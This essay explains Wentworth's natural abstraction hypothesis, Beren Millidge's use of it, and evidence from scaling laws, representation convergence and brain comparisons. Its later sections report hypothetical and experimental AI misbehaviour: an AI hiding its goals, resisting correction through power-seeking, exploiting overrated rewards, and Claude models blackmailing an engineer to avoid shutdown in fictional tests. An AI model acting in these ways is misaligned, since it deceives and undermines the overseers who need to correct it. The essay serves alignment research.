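# Beren Millidge and the natural abstraction hypothesis

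## What Wentworth claims and how Millidge uses it

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is the conjecture that the world contains a fairly small set of useful summaries, and that very different minds will learn to think in terms of them. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of a vast number of molecules in a single number. Beren Millidge, who works in machine learning and neuroscience, uses the hypothesis to argue that AI systems trained on human data will form human-like concepts, including concepts of human values.

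Wentworth began studying abstraction because he hoped to understand agents through the abstractions they use. His 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's episode *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, therefore covers how *E. coli* bacteria find sugar and whether a financial market is an agent. Natural abstractions would help alignment more directly. According to the introductory article *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, if superintelligent systems reliably used about the same concepts as people do, nothing fundamental would prevent people from working out what goes on inside them, and perhaps from editing their goals.

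### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the connections between them. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, the resulting pattern of activity is its representation of that input. Neuroscientists use the same word for the pattern of firing that encodes something in a brain. Each pattern can be treated as a point, with one coordinate per unit, and the space of all such points is the latent space. Related concepts are close together in this space, so "dog" is near "wolf" and far from "invoice".

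Unsupervised learning is training without labels, in which the learner predicts some parts of its data from others. A language model does this when it predicts the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a score called a reward, and shifts towards whatever brought more of it. A reward model is the part of the learner, or of its training, that assigns this score. Chatbot developers often train one on people's ratings of answers.

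A system can learn what honesty is from prediction alone without being motivated to be honest. Wentworth's hypothesis is about the concept and doesn't cover the motivation.

### The hypothesis in its parts

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). First, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Second, a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same summaries. Third, these summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use.

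Some of Wentworth's claims could be true without the others. Hardly anyone would dispute that good summaries exist, since engineers design chips without tracking electrons. The claim that there are few enough of them for different minds to find the same ones is stronger, and the claim that human vocabulary largely consists of them is stronger still. If all advanced AI systems used the same summaries as each other but different ones from us, two of Wentworth's claims would be true, but that would not help with alignment.

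Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made the convergence claim more exact in a 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*. One mind may track a rotating gear's speed, another its temperature and another its mass, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. Minds therefore draw different subsets of abstractions from a common pool. The pool also has to be roughly discrete. If minds used every possible blend of speed and temperature, there would be a continuum of slightly different concepts and no fact about which one a word referred to. Wentworth argues for discreteness on the grounds that people learn words from a handful of examples. He maintains that two people who both have a concept of snow do not end up with concepts that are arbitrarily close yet different, although someone from a tropical island may have no such concept.

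At the time of the review, Wentworth provisionally took "a wide variety" of minds to mean distributed systems that local selection pressures produce, which would include evolved animals and trained networks. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he gave perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right that natural abstraction will fail in the cases that matter.

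*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest version of the claim. It draws on convergent evolution, which gave sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins much the same shape from very different ancestors. On this view, systems arrive at the same abstraction when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Their agreement may be real and useful but may still break when the architecture or the training changes.

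### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have since formalized the core of the idea. For a system with parts X₁, …, Xₙ, a natural latent is a variable Λ that meets two conditions, at least approximately.

Mediation: once you know Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another.

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ)

Redundancy: you can leave out any one part and still recover Λ. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the parts except the i-th,

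P(Λ | X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(Λ | X₋ᵢ) for every i.

For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and gets 600 heads, that suggests a bias of about 0.6. Leaving out one of the heads changes the estimate to 599/999, or about 0.5996, and leaving out one of the tails changes it to 600/999, or about 0.6006. No single flip moves the estimate by more than about 0.0006, which is small beside the uncertainty of about 0.015 that remains after 1,000 flips, so redundancy approximately holds. Mediation holds too. While the bias is unknown, each flip is evidence about the others, because a run of heads suggests a coin weighted towards heads. Once the bias is known, the first 999 flips give no further information about the last.

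Other candidates fail. The complete record of flips satisfies mediation trivially, since nothing remains to be learned, but it fails redundancy because nobody can recover a missing flip from the rest. A constant, such as the number 7, satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because knowing it leaves the flips informative about each other. The exact count of heads also fails mediation, because if you know there were 600 heads and have seen 999 flips, you can work out the last one by subtraction.

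The two conditions are useful together because they leave little room for choice. Suppose Λ satisfies mediation, and another quantity Λ′ can be computed from the parts with any one missing. Hold Λ fixed and redraw the parts one at a time. Mediation means that redrawing one part requires no change in the others, and Λ′ can be computed from those others, so it does not change either. Λ′ is therefore still the same after every part has been redrawn, which means that Λ determines it. If both quantities satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and they carry the same information. If the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up and the conclusion is approximate too. Two minds that divide a system into the same parts, make the same predictions about it, and each use a natural latent must therefore use equivalent latents, even if the minds differ internally.

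The result is real, but its conditions do not fit everyday concepts neatly. You cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, but you can remove many more atoms than one and still recognise the dog. When a commenter raised this, Wentworth agreed that neither requiring every part to reveal the latent nor requiring all parts but one to reveal it was right for most ordinary abstraction, and called it an active topic. The conditions also admit latents that few minds would have any use for. If two painters copy the same arbitrary tangle of green lines, for example, the tangle is a natural latent of their two paintings.

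### The 2023 critique and the state of the programme

Chan and colleagues tried to make Wentworth's programme easier to follow, and much of their criticism came from the attempt. Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and proofs informally, over many posts, so a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Chan and colleagues wrote out several of the proofs themselves. They also separated the claim that minds converge on similar abstractions from the claim that redundant or conserved information is the right way to describe those abstractions mathematically. Networks might well share concepts that Wentworth's formalism describes badly.

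They complained that the theorems applied to infinite limits, whereas real abstraction happens in finite systems; that the definitions depended on the choice of variables; and that the results did not address how a mind would encode an abstraction. Also, no major empirical test had appeared in the almost two years since Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

In his reply, Wentworth agreed with the critics about encoding and infinite limits, said he was already working on both, and admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in one of his stronger claims. But he defended his view on the choice of variables, arguing that physical influence is local and that this leads every mind to divide up the world in much the same way. The critics were not persuaded, because a physicist may reasonably describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from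 it, and the centre of mass depends on every particle at once.

Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments to find the right answers and had little interest in producing a defensible proof for outsiders. This is a sensible way to do early research, but outsiders who want evidence for convergence have to look elsewhere, mostly to work on neural networks and brains that does not draw on his theory.

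In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) calls natural latents "a major foothold" and says the main effort has moved to looking for the next one. He splits the remaining work into two halves, one of which starts from the territory, meaning physical systems themselves. In a box of gas, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only the conserved quantities (energy, particle number and volume) are useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence all face this limit because it comes from the gas. Wentworth generalises this in his Telephone Theorem, under which information that survives over a long enough distance or time must be approximately conserved.

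This half still lacks an account of how minds would represent such quantities and of the laws that relate them. For example, natural latents may identify pressure and temperature as the variables to track without supplying the gas law.

The other half starts from minds. Researchers would train different networks on real-world data, look for what the networks represent in common, and infer the structure of the world from that. Wentworth calls this half "much more wide open". Millidge's arguments belong here, since they concern learners and their data far more than physics.

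### Millidge's use of the term

Millidge came to AI from the study of the brain. According to his curriculum vitae, he took a first degree in psychology, philosophy and linguistics at Oxford, then a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, which he finished in 2021. He returned to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher at the MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit. According to the unit's notice, *A warm welcome to Beren*, he aimed to merge the two fields to understand how intelligence works in brains and eventually in machines. Millidge's biography says he was head of research at the alignment company Conjecture, briefly a cofounder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, and is now a cofounder of the AI company Zyphra, where he leads the technical teams.

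People in AI alignment know Millidge mainly for his essays. His forum profile lists "Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear", "Gradient hacking is extremely difficult" and "The Computational Anatomy of Human Values", among others. He relies on natural abstraction most openly in the last of these, published in April 2023. It gives a speculative account of how the brain forms values, which he says is almost certainly wrong in many details. He doesn't define the hypothesis or mention Wentworth, and he writes for readers who already know the term.

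In the essay, Millidge cites the hypothesis as one reason not to be surprised that language areas in the brain and large language models have similar representations. Another reason he gives is that both learn by prediction from roughly similar language. He describes human values as "to some extent, natural abstractions within linguistic space", and says they form when people try to explain one another's behaviour. He also expects larger models to acquire better concepts of human values, provided they train on human data.

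That proviso makes his claim narrower than Wentworth's. A commenter on the essay asked whether more powerful models might predict human behaviour using abstractions quite unlike human values. Millidge replied that this was possible but unlikely, because human concepts arise from the same kind of unsupervised learning and people discuss those concepts in the text that models train on. He thought a model might pick up extra concepts too subtle for humans, but would probably also learn ours about as well as one person learns another's. In a later forum comment, he allowed that things would be different for a truly arbitrary morality absent from human writing. His argument needs only the more modest hypothesis that similar pressures and similar data produce similar concepts. It doesn't require that an alien who had never read human writing would arrive at honesty or fairness.

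Millidge calls values natural, but he also insists, in another of his forum comments, that they come out of a very long process of social construction. These claims are compatible on Chan and colleagues' reading, which allows human inventions to be natural abstractions, so that a car is probably as good an example as a tree. Once people organise their talk and conduct around fairness, anyone who wants to predict them has reason to learn the concept. Wentworth has been more guarded. In a forum comment he put at least 85% probability on the things humans care about being natural abstractions, but called it more uncertain whether human values are one in their own right.

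Millidge comes closest to saying whether he believes the full hypothesis near the end of the April 2023 essay, where he sketches how alignment might go. In the most benign case, "the natural abstraction hypothesis is strongly true", values are among the natural abstractions, and models tend to stay within a broadly sensible range of human values even when their concepts differ from ours. In a harder case, natural abstractions are only "fairly true" and the margin for error is thin. In the worst case, any mismatch is fatal. He thought the early evidence from language models pointed to one of the two better cases, but said that nobody knew which case was the real one. He also judged the evidence inconclusive on whether a strong superintelligence would develop an ontology (its basic stock of concepts) that humans could not follow.

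Millidge's later writing is mostly about other subjects. The feed of *Beren's Blog* from March 2025 to April 2026 has twenty posts, on subjects from reward hacking to space warfare, and none has natural abstraction in its title. One post gives his first thoughts on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn. Wentworth thinks the mind-first work will probably need this theory.

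## Why networks and brains might learn the same concepts

Either natural abstraction or similar training could explain why language models and the brain's language areas have similar representations. Millidge did not need to choose between them, but they have different implications for future systems. If the similarity comes from the structure of the world, a system that learns only from cameras or laboratory instruments should learn much the same concepts as one trained on text. If it comes from shared human data, it should weaken as training data becomes less like human writing. And if it exists because networks and the cortex happen to learn in similar ways, a new architecture could end it.

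### Millidge's account of learning

Most of Millidge's explanation of why networks learn what they learn is in essays about scaling laws, the regular patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as the model or its training data grow. Neither of the two main essays mentions the natural abstraction hypothesis by name, so the link between the essays and the hypothesis is an inference.

In *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025), Millidge argues that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets and secondarily of models, though he describes himself as "pretty uncertain". He starts from a dataset's covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of measured quantities varies together. Its eigenvectors are the separate patterns of variation in the data, which Millidge calls features, and each feature's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for. In large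 natural datasets the eigenvalues follow a power law, so a few features explain most of the variation and a very long tail of smaller ones explains the rest.

Linear networks provably learn all features at once, each at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue, so they finish learning those with the largest eigenvalues first. Millidge hypothesizes that ordinary networks behave in almost the same way. He compares a larger model to a larger telescope, which resolves finer detail in the same patch of sky.

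For example, suppose feature k has eigenvalue 1/k² and takes k² training steps to learn. A network that trains for 10,000 steps learns the first 100 features, since 100² is 10,000. A network that trains for 1,000,000 steps learns the first 1,000, including the 100 that the first network learned. Those 100 features account for about 99.4% of the variation, and the next 900 add only about 0.5%. The two networks therefore share the features that explain nearly all of the variation, and the extra features in the second network capture fine detail.

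This would be a simple mechanism for convergence. It also fits Millidge's expectation that a powerful model might acquire concepts too subtle for people while still learning ours. But the second network learns all of the first network's features only because both learn from the same data. In another dataset, the same features could have different eigenvalues, and a network would then learn them in a different order.

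Two networks could learn the same 100-dimensional space but divide it into different concepts, because if two features have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them describes the data equally well. Wentworth's hypothesis requires a roughly discrete pool of abstractions, which a covariance matrix alone doesn't guarantee.

In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), Millidge says that a well-designed network becomes "a compressed mirror of the dataset", provided its training objective is broad enough. Predicting the next word is a broad objective because almost any regularity in the text helps a network do it. Labelling parts of speech is a narrow one, since a network can do it well while ignoring most of what the text contains.

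He also corrects his earlier essay, saying that a power-law spectrum is necessary for this kind of learning but not sufficient. For example, a dataset could pool flips from many coins whose biases are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. Its surface statistics may look like a power law, but the only thing to learn about each coin is its bias, so a learner soon has nothing left to learn. Natural data must therefore contain new predictive information at every scale.

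Millidge thinks networks and brains learn the same concepts because the world is hierarchical and vastly more complex than any learner. Living things divide into kingdoms, phyla and eventually species, and a book divides into chapters, paragraphs and words. Each level down has exponentially more distinctions, and each distinction is exponentially rarer. If these effects cancel out, every level carries about as much information as the one above. If lower levels carried much less, a few coarse facts would determine everything and a simple learner would be enough. If they carried much more, the world would look like noise. Millidge argues that general intelligences are likely to arise only in a world near this balance.

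Millidge's view is close to Wentworth's here, since both explain what minds learn by the structure of the world. They differ about how much there is to learn. In Wentworth's example of a box of gas, only a handful of quantities are useful, whereas Millidge's hierarchy is practically endless. Different learners could agree on its upper levels without ever learning all the lower ones.

Developers can also change the order in which a network learns features. Millidge supposes that features of advanced mathematics start at about rank 1,000,000 in an ordinary web crawl. Filtering the crawl and adding synthetic mathematics might move them up to rank 100,000 or 10,000, which would make them ten to a hundred times easier to learn. So developers partly decide which features a model learns, even if the features themselves come from the world.

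### Testing the account against scaling laws

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested whether scaling laws need power-law data. They built a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections, and let a simulated walker move along the connections at random. They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the walker's next node. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but prediction error still fell along a power law as the networks and datasets grew.

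This counts against Millidge's claim that a power-law spectrum is necessary. Ordinary sampling error is part of the explanation. Someone who estimated the probabilities by counting D of the walker's steps would have an excess error that shrinks roughly as 1/D, which is itself a power law. Millidge allowed for something similar in his first essay, where he notes that random Gaussian data produce their own scaling law. The existence of a scaling law therefore shows little about the data.

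The steepness of the curve is more informative. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly natural text and measured how steeply error fell as the networks grew. The exponent for model size, which measures this steepness, was 0.98 for text generated from the frequencies of adjacent word pairs, 0.55 for text from a one-layer language model, and about 0.50 for both text from a two-layer model and real web text.

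Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted an exponent from the text itself. They worked with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and measured two properties of a body of text:

- Correlations between tokens n places apart weaken roughly as n^(−β).
- Uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor roughly as n^(−γ) as the number n of preceding tokens grows.

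A training set of P tokens has sampling noise of about 1/√P in each measured correlation. A network can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance n\* at which n\*^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which gives n\* = P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the error that remains above the floor is about n\*^(−γ), and so

excess error ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.265/(2 × 0.94), or about 0.141. Transformers trained from scratch improved at rates compatible with both predictions, which Cagnetta and colleagues made without fitting anything to the learning curves.

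This is good evidence for the more general idea that capable learners mirror their data. The learner still matters, since Cagnetta and colleagues expect that their theory doesn't cover shallow networks. Their tests also covered only dependencies spanning a few tens of tokens, and current models handle far longer ones.

A learning curve measures how well a network predicts, but not how it makes its predictions. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge says that clear scaling laws exist only for prediction error on a fixed kind of training data. Two networks could have identical curves but different concepts, so testing whether they share concepts requires comparing their representations.

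### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the things that cast them.

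For their main measure of similarity, they find the nearest neighbours of each item in a collection in two networks' latent spaces, and count what fraction the two lists have in common. A score of 1 means the lists are always identical. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16. They left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

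They suggest several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so a network that must do many tasks has fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The first cause comes mostly from the world and the data, and the other two come from the learner. They also admit a social cause, since researchers often try to build systems that think like people and run them on similar hardware.

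There is a mathematical argument too, for an idealised world in which every observation corresponds to exactly one event. A learner that distinguishes things that occur together from things that do not will, under certain conditions, represent the similarity of a and b as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

up to a constant. This is the logarithm of how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. The value is the same whether the learner sees the events or reads about them, so both kinds of learner end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues illustrated this with colours. They recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from which colours appear together in images, and a similar one from language.

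Real observations are incomplete. The word "apple" doesn't indicate whether the apple is red or green, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. The argument therefore applies least to abstract concepts, which include many of those that interest Millidge.

Later work has narrowed the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that large networks can look similar by chance. Some measures give wide networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated, and deep networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which pictures and measured how high the scores went by chance.

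Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models are thus more similar to vision models in which items they place close together, but there is little sign that the distances between items also become more similar.

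In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then repeated the comparison on larger collections. The original had only 1,024 items, so an item's ten nearest neighbours made up about 1% of the collection and could be quite different from it. With 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a collection that large, a car's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

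Agreement between image and text models did hold up when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhoods grow in proportion to the collection. The two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference, because longer captions stopped improving agreement at between 100 and 250 words. Six language models ordered the items within a category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the fine structure is not just noise.

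Conclusions still depend heavily on the choice of measure. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions. But the split between coarse and fine structure is roughly what one would expect if networks mirror their data. Pictures and text both reflect large divisions in the world, such as the one between cars and dogs, but record different details. Networks that learn from the same medium can also share the details.

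Even the coarse agreement may come from human choices rather than from the world itself, since people took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what to put online. Koepke and colleagues say that a broad match is to be expected from overlapping internet data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore offers a more modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever generates their observations. That reading is enough for Millidge's claim, which concerns models trained on human data, but Wentworth's claim requires more.

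Translation between latent spaces is another kind of evidence. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a vision model and a language model could answer questions about pictures once a single linear map was fitted to connect them. Other researchers have translated between embedding spaces (latent spaces that networks use to encode items such as texts) without matched examples. One method requires that a point translated into the other space and back return to where it started. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to large collections of pictures and text.

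A successful translation shows that two spaces have a similar layout, but not that either contains a natural latent, and none of the similarity scores tests for one. Wentworth still called this line of work wide open in 2025, when the Platonic hypothesis was already well known.

### Comparisons with brains

*Alignment between Brains and AI*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared 630 vision and language models with brain scans of people looking at natural photographs. Models that performed better resembled brain activity more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 among language models and 0.53 among vision models. These correlations describe a trend across models, not how closely any one model matches the brain.

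Nobody had trained the models to imitate brains, and the resemblance appeared early in training, before the models became good at their tasks. Vision models best matched the visual areas, while language models best matched areas involved in memory and in combining information. The volunteers were looking at pictures, so the language result concerns the meaning of what they saw. It supports the general idea that networks and brains converge but doesn't test Millidge's remark about language areas.

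A language model learns from text that human brains produced, so it might resemble a brain partly because the text carries traces of how brains organise things. We therefore can't tell from the resemblance alone how much of it comes from the world and how much from human data. Comparisons with other animals help a little, because macaques live in the same physical world as we do but don't learn from text.

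*Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* compares more than 200 networks with macaques, American adults and children, and Tsimane people, who live in the Bolivian Amazon. The task was to choose which picture goes with a sample picture. The match depended on what the pictures showed in the least abstract version, on the regularity of shapes in a harder one, and on relations in the most abstract.

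As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' and monkeys' choices moved further from those of human adults. Yet the networks' internal representations shared structure with those of every human group, so similar representations evidently don't guarantee similar judgements. How closely the networks matched people also depended on their architecture, size and training, and on whether that training included language. If the physical world were enough to determine the concepts, these differences should have mattered less.

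On present evidence, networks and brains probably share some broad categories because of how the world is structured, while much of their finer agreement comes from shared human data and their similarity as learners. It is therefore reasonable to expect human-like concepts from a network trained on human writing, but there is only weak reason to expect them from one that learns mainly by trial and error in a simulation.

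Adversarial images are a reason for caution even when networks and people seem to agree completely. In a well-known example, people and an image classifier both recognise a photograph of a panda. Someone then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, calculated to mislead the classifier. People still see a panda, but the classifier confidently labels it a gibbon. The altered picture often fools other classifiers too, so the networks rely on something they share with each other but not with us. Similarity scores and brain correlations are averaged over ordinary inputs, so they would not reveal this difference.

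## Whether AI systems will learn human values and act on them

A network trained on human writing will probably learn concepts such as honesty and fairness, because people write about both constantly, but it might still behave dishonestly. In his April 2023 essay on human values, Millidge approaches this problem by asking how people come to care about honesty.

### Millidge's account of human values

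Millidge thinks people are nothing like the agents theorists often describe, which maximise a utility function that gives every outcome a fixed score. People often don't know what they want, hold values that contradict each other, and act against the values they profess. A conversation or a new circle of friends can change their minds. He thinks all this follows from how the brain works and is more than ordinary irrationality.

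In his sketch, the brain's sensory and language areas build a world model by predicting their inputs. Deeper structures called the basal ganglia run reinforcement learning on primary rewards such as food, and the prefrontal cortex uses both to plan. Primary rewards strongly guide a hungry person, but they give a well-fed person almost no guidance about how to spend a free afternoon. That person instead asks "what should I do?", and the answer comes from a world model that has absorbed the surrounding culture.

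This world model contains value concepts partly because they help to explain and predict other people's behaviour, and Millidge calls them natural abstractions in this sense. He gives more weight to the way people constantly talk about values and judge one another by them. Parents also teach values deliberately.

At first, a child may understand what honesty is without caring about it. The concept starts to motivate the child when the brain's reward areas, which receive input from the cortex, associate it with reward. This association is fairly easy to learn because the concept is already prominent and adults praise honest behaviour. People also form habits of thought around their values, and these habits can outlast the values.

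A reward model that scores points in latent space will give similar scores to neighbouring points. Suppose it scores a concept by the first of two coordinates. A concept at (1, 0) scores 1, and another at (0.2, 0.98) scores 0.2. If people keep hearing the two mentioned together, the second may drift to (0.8, 0.6) and score 0.8, although nobody has rewarded it. Millidge thinks that most propaganda works this way and that the same process explains why logically unrelated political opinions cluster together.

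He saw something similar in ChatGPT, which would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI's raters had scored songs about either man, and thought the model had generalised from a broader association between parties and approval.

Much of the essay draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, but the two disagree about what matters most. Byrnes concentrates on innate reward circuits. Millidge thinks the values people would want an AI to have are mostly learned linguistic concepts, and that an AI could learn them without the appetites that often conflict with them in humans.

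### Three problems and three worlds

Millidge divides alignment into three problems:

1. The AI needs concepts of human values that are close to the real ones.
2. Reinforcement learning has to make the AI pursue those concepts.
3. The resulting values have to withstand optimisation, both by the AI itself and by outsiders trying to manipulate it.

Millidge expected scale to solve most of the problem of learning concepts of human values, since larger models fit human data better. He was much less sure about steering reinforcement learning towards the right concepts. If a rater rewards an answer that is honest, polite and flattering, the reward could be for any of those qualities, and the model may learn the wrong one. He thought steering would get easier with scale, because a larger model has a clearer concept of honesty and trainers can explain in words why they gave the reward. But he didn't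 know whether existing methods use the moral concepts a model already has or train new ones into it, and guessed that they do some of each.

Robustness is difficult because any system that searches for highly rated actions also favors actions that are rated too highly by mistake. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one plan in a thousand. A planner that considers ten plans will rarely find one of these, but a planner that considers a million will find about a thousand, and will probably choose one because of its high score. A better concept of human values makes such mistakes rarer, but a more powerful search finds more of those that remain.

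Millidge's three possible worlds differ in how closely an AI's value concepts match ours and in how much mismatch humanity could survive. Natural abstraction affects only the first of these. In the benign world, developers could get alignment more or less by asking for it. In the harder world, seeking power is useful for so many goals that even a small mismatch could make an AI resist correction. Developers would have to choose training data very carefully, monitor their systems closely and avoid building extremely superhuman ones.

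In the worst world, even as much agreement as there is between two people would not be enough, so natural abstraction would not prevent disaster. Millidge attributes this view to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Millidge thinks the standard is impossible to meet, partly because there is no single coherent set of human values to match. If this is our world, he thinks the only solution is not to build such capable systems.

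### Whether values are natural in Wentworth's sense

Millidge describes values as messy concepts that change over time and don't form a coherent system. They could still be natural abstractions. The temperature of a gas changes too, and "chair" is a useful concept even though its boundaries are vague.

"Human values" can mean either the concepts people use or how they weigh those concepts against each other. Two people may share a concept of liberty but disagree about how much security to give up for it. Wentworth's estimate of at least 85% covers only the concepts. He had earlier given about a 70% chance that the concepts are natural abstractions and the wider hypothesis is also true. He gave no estimate for human values themselves, and said his main reason for doubt was that values differ so much between cultures.

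His formal conditions make the difference clearer. If 1,000 people hear about a broken promise, nearly all will agree that someone broke it, so you could leave out any one person and still recover the shared concept. If you ask how much money would justify breaking the promise, the answers will vary widely. You can still easily recover the distribution of answers from 999 people, so the distribution may be a natural latent, but it doesn't determine which answer an AI should act on.

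Millidge can therefore reasonably call individual value concepts "natural" within a culture that discusses them. There is much less support for calling human values as a whole a natural target, but he doesn't seem to need that stronger claim in the benign world, where staying within a sensible range is enough.

### If natural abstraction fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth considers a world in which human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into an AI's internal terms. Developers could not give such an AI human values, or even rely on it to follow instructions, because instructions are made of human concepts. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would be preserving its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted that concept equally well but needed fewer resources. It would also know that its goals differed from ours, and so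 would have a reason to hide its own.

Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that world, though he considers such a world unlikely. He calls the scenario oversimplified. A more realistic version is that a translation exists but is very long, so developers would need extreme precision to instil it.

In the comments, Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI. He was more worried about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand. He considers both human values and corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, heavily reflective.

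Another commenter answered that predicting people requires modelling what goes on inside them, including what they are trying to achieve. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes. This is a good reply in the case of an AI that learns from human data, and it is close to Millidge's own argument. But the commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

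Yudkowsky suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can point an AI in any intended direction. Wentworth said he also doubted that it can, and that his hopes mostly lay elsewhere. So although Wentworth thinks natural abstraction probably holds, he is more pessimistic than Millidge about steering AI.

### Whether alignment generalises further than capabilities

A common argument for pessimism is that an AI's abilities will extend to new situations better than its good behaviour will. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge argues for the reverse, on five grounds:

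- Reward models are often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large model, which suggests that judging outcomes is easier than producing them.
- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle.
- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.
- People rarely go wrong by mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. Mostly they don't know what they want or can't bring it about.
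- Young children know when things aren't going their way long before they can do much about it.

Millidge concludes that values come almost "for free" from unsupervised learning because people discuss them so much. His argument about small reward models seems the strongest, though it is mainly evidence that the large model already represents what the reward model needs. His comparison with proofs is weaker, because a proof checker applies exact rules, whereas a reward model is a learned approximation that a capable planner can exploit. He acknowledges this danger near the end of the essay and says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error.

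Byrnes replied in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He accepts that people can have preferences about things they can't do. For example, he has no idea how to make a super-plague but opposes making one. An AI that was robustly motivated to respect such preferences could therefore apply them well beyond its current abilities, but he asks whether its motivation would be robust.

He is thinking of future systems that keep learning on their own, find new options and revise their concepts as they go. To illustrate the danger, he imagines a demigod who designs early humans to pass on their genes and returns after 100,000 years to find people doing many things she never planned for. Even AI systems that behaved well in training might similarly surprise their developers by what they come to want.

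Byrnes considers several possible solutions, such as keeping people involved in every new discovery or using interpretability to choose an AI's goals directly. He leans pessimistic about them, though he doesn't think any is certain to fail. He also doubts that obedience to human preferences would be enough, because governments fund research on dangerous viruses whose risks, in his view, far exceed the benefits. This is a fair objection to Millidge's claim that people rarely misjudge bad outcomes.

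*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that a model can test its factual beliefs against the world but not its values. If a model has learned a false rule that answers involving logarithms usually begin with 2, its calculations will fail when it designs a bridge, and it can find the mistake. If it has instead learned a desire to make people dependent on it, no outside evidence will show that the desire is wrong, and the model will judge it by the values it already has.

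The Goodfire essay doesn't assume that the AI is confused about what its trainers want, so it is compatible with Millidge's claim that models will understand our values. But it undermines the inference that a model that understands our values will reliably act on them.

### Evidence on knowing a value and acting on it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is directly relevant to this step. It reports experiments on why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

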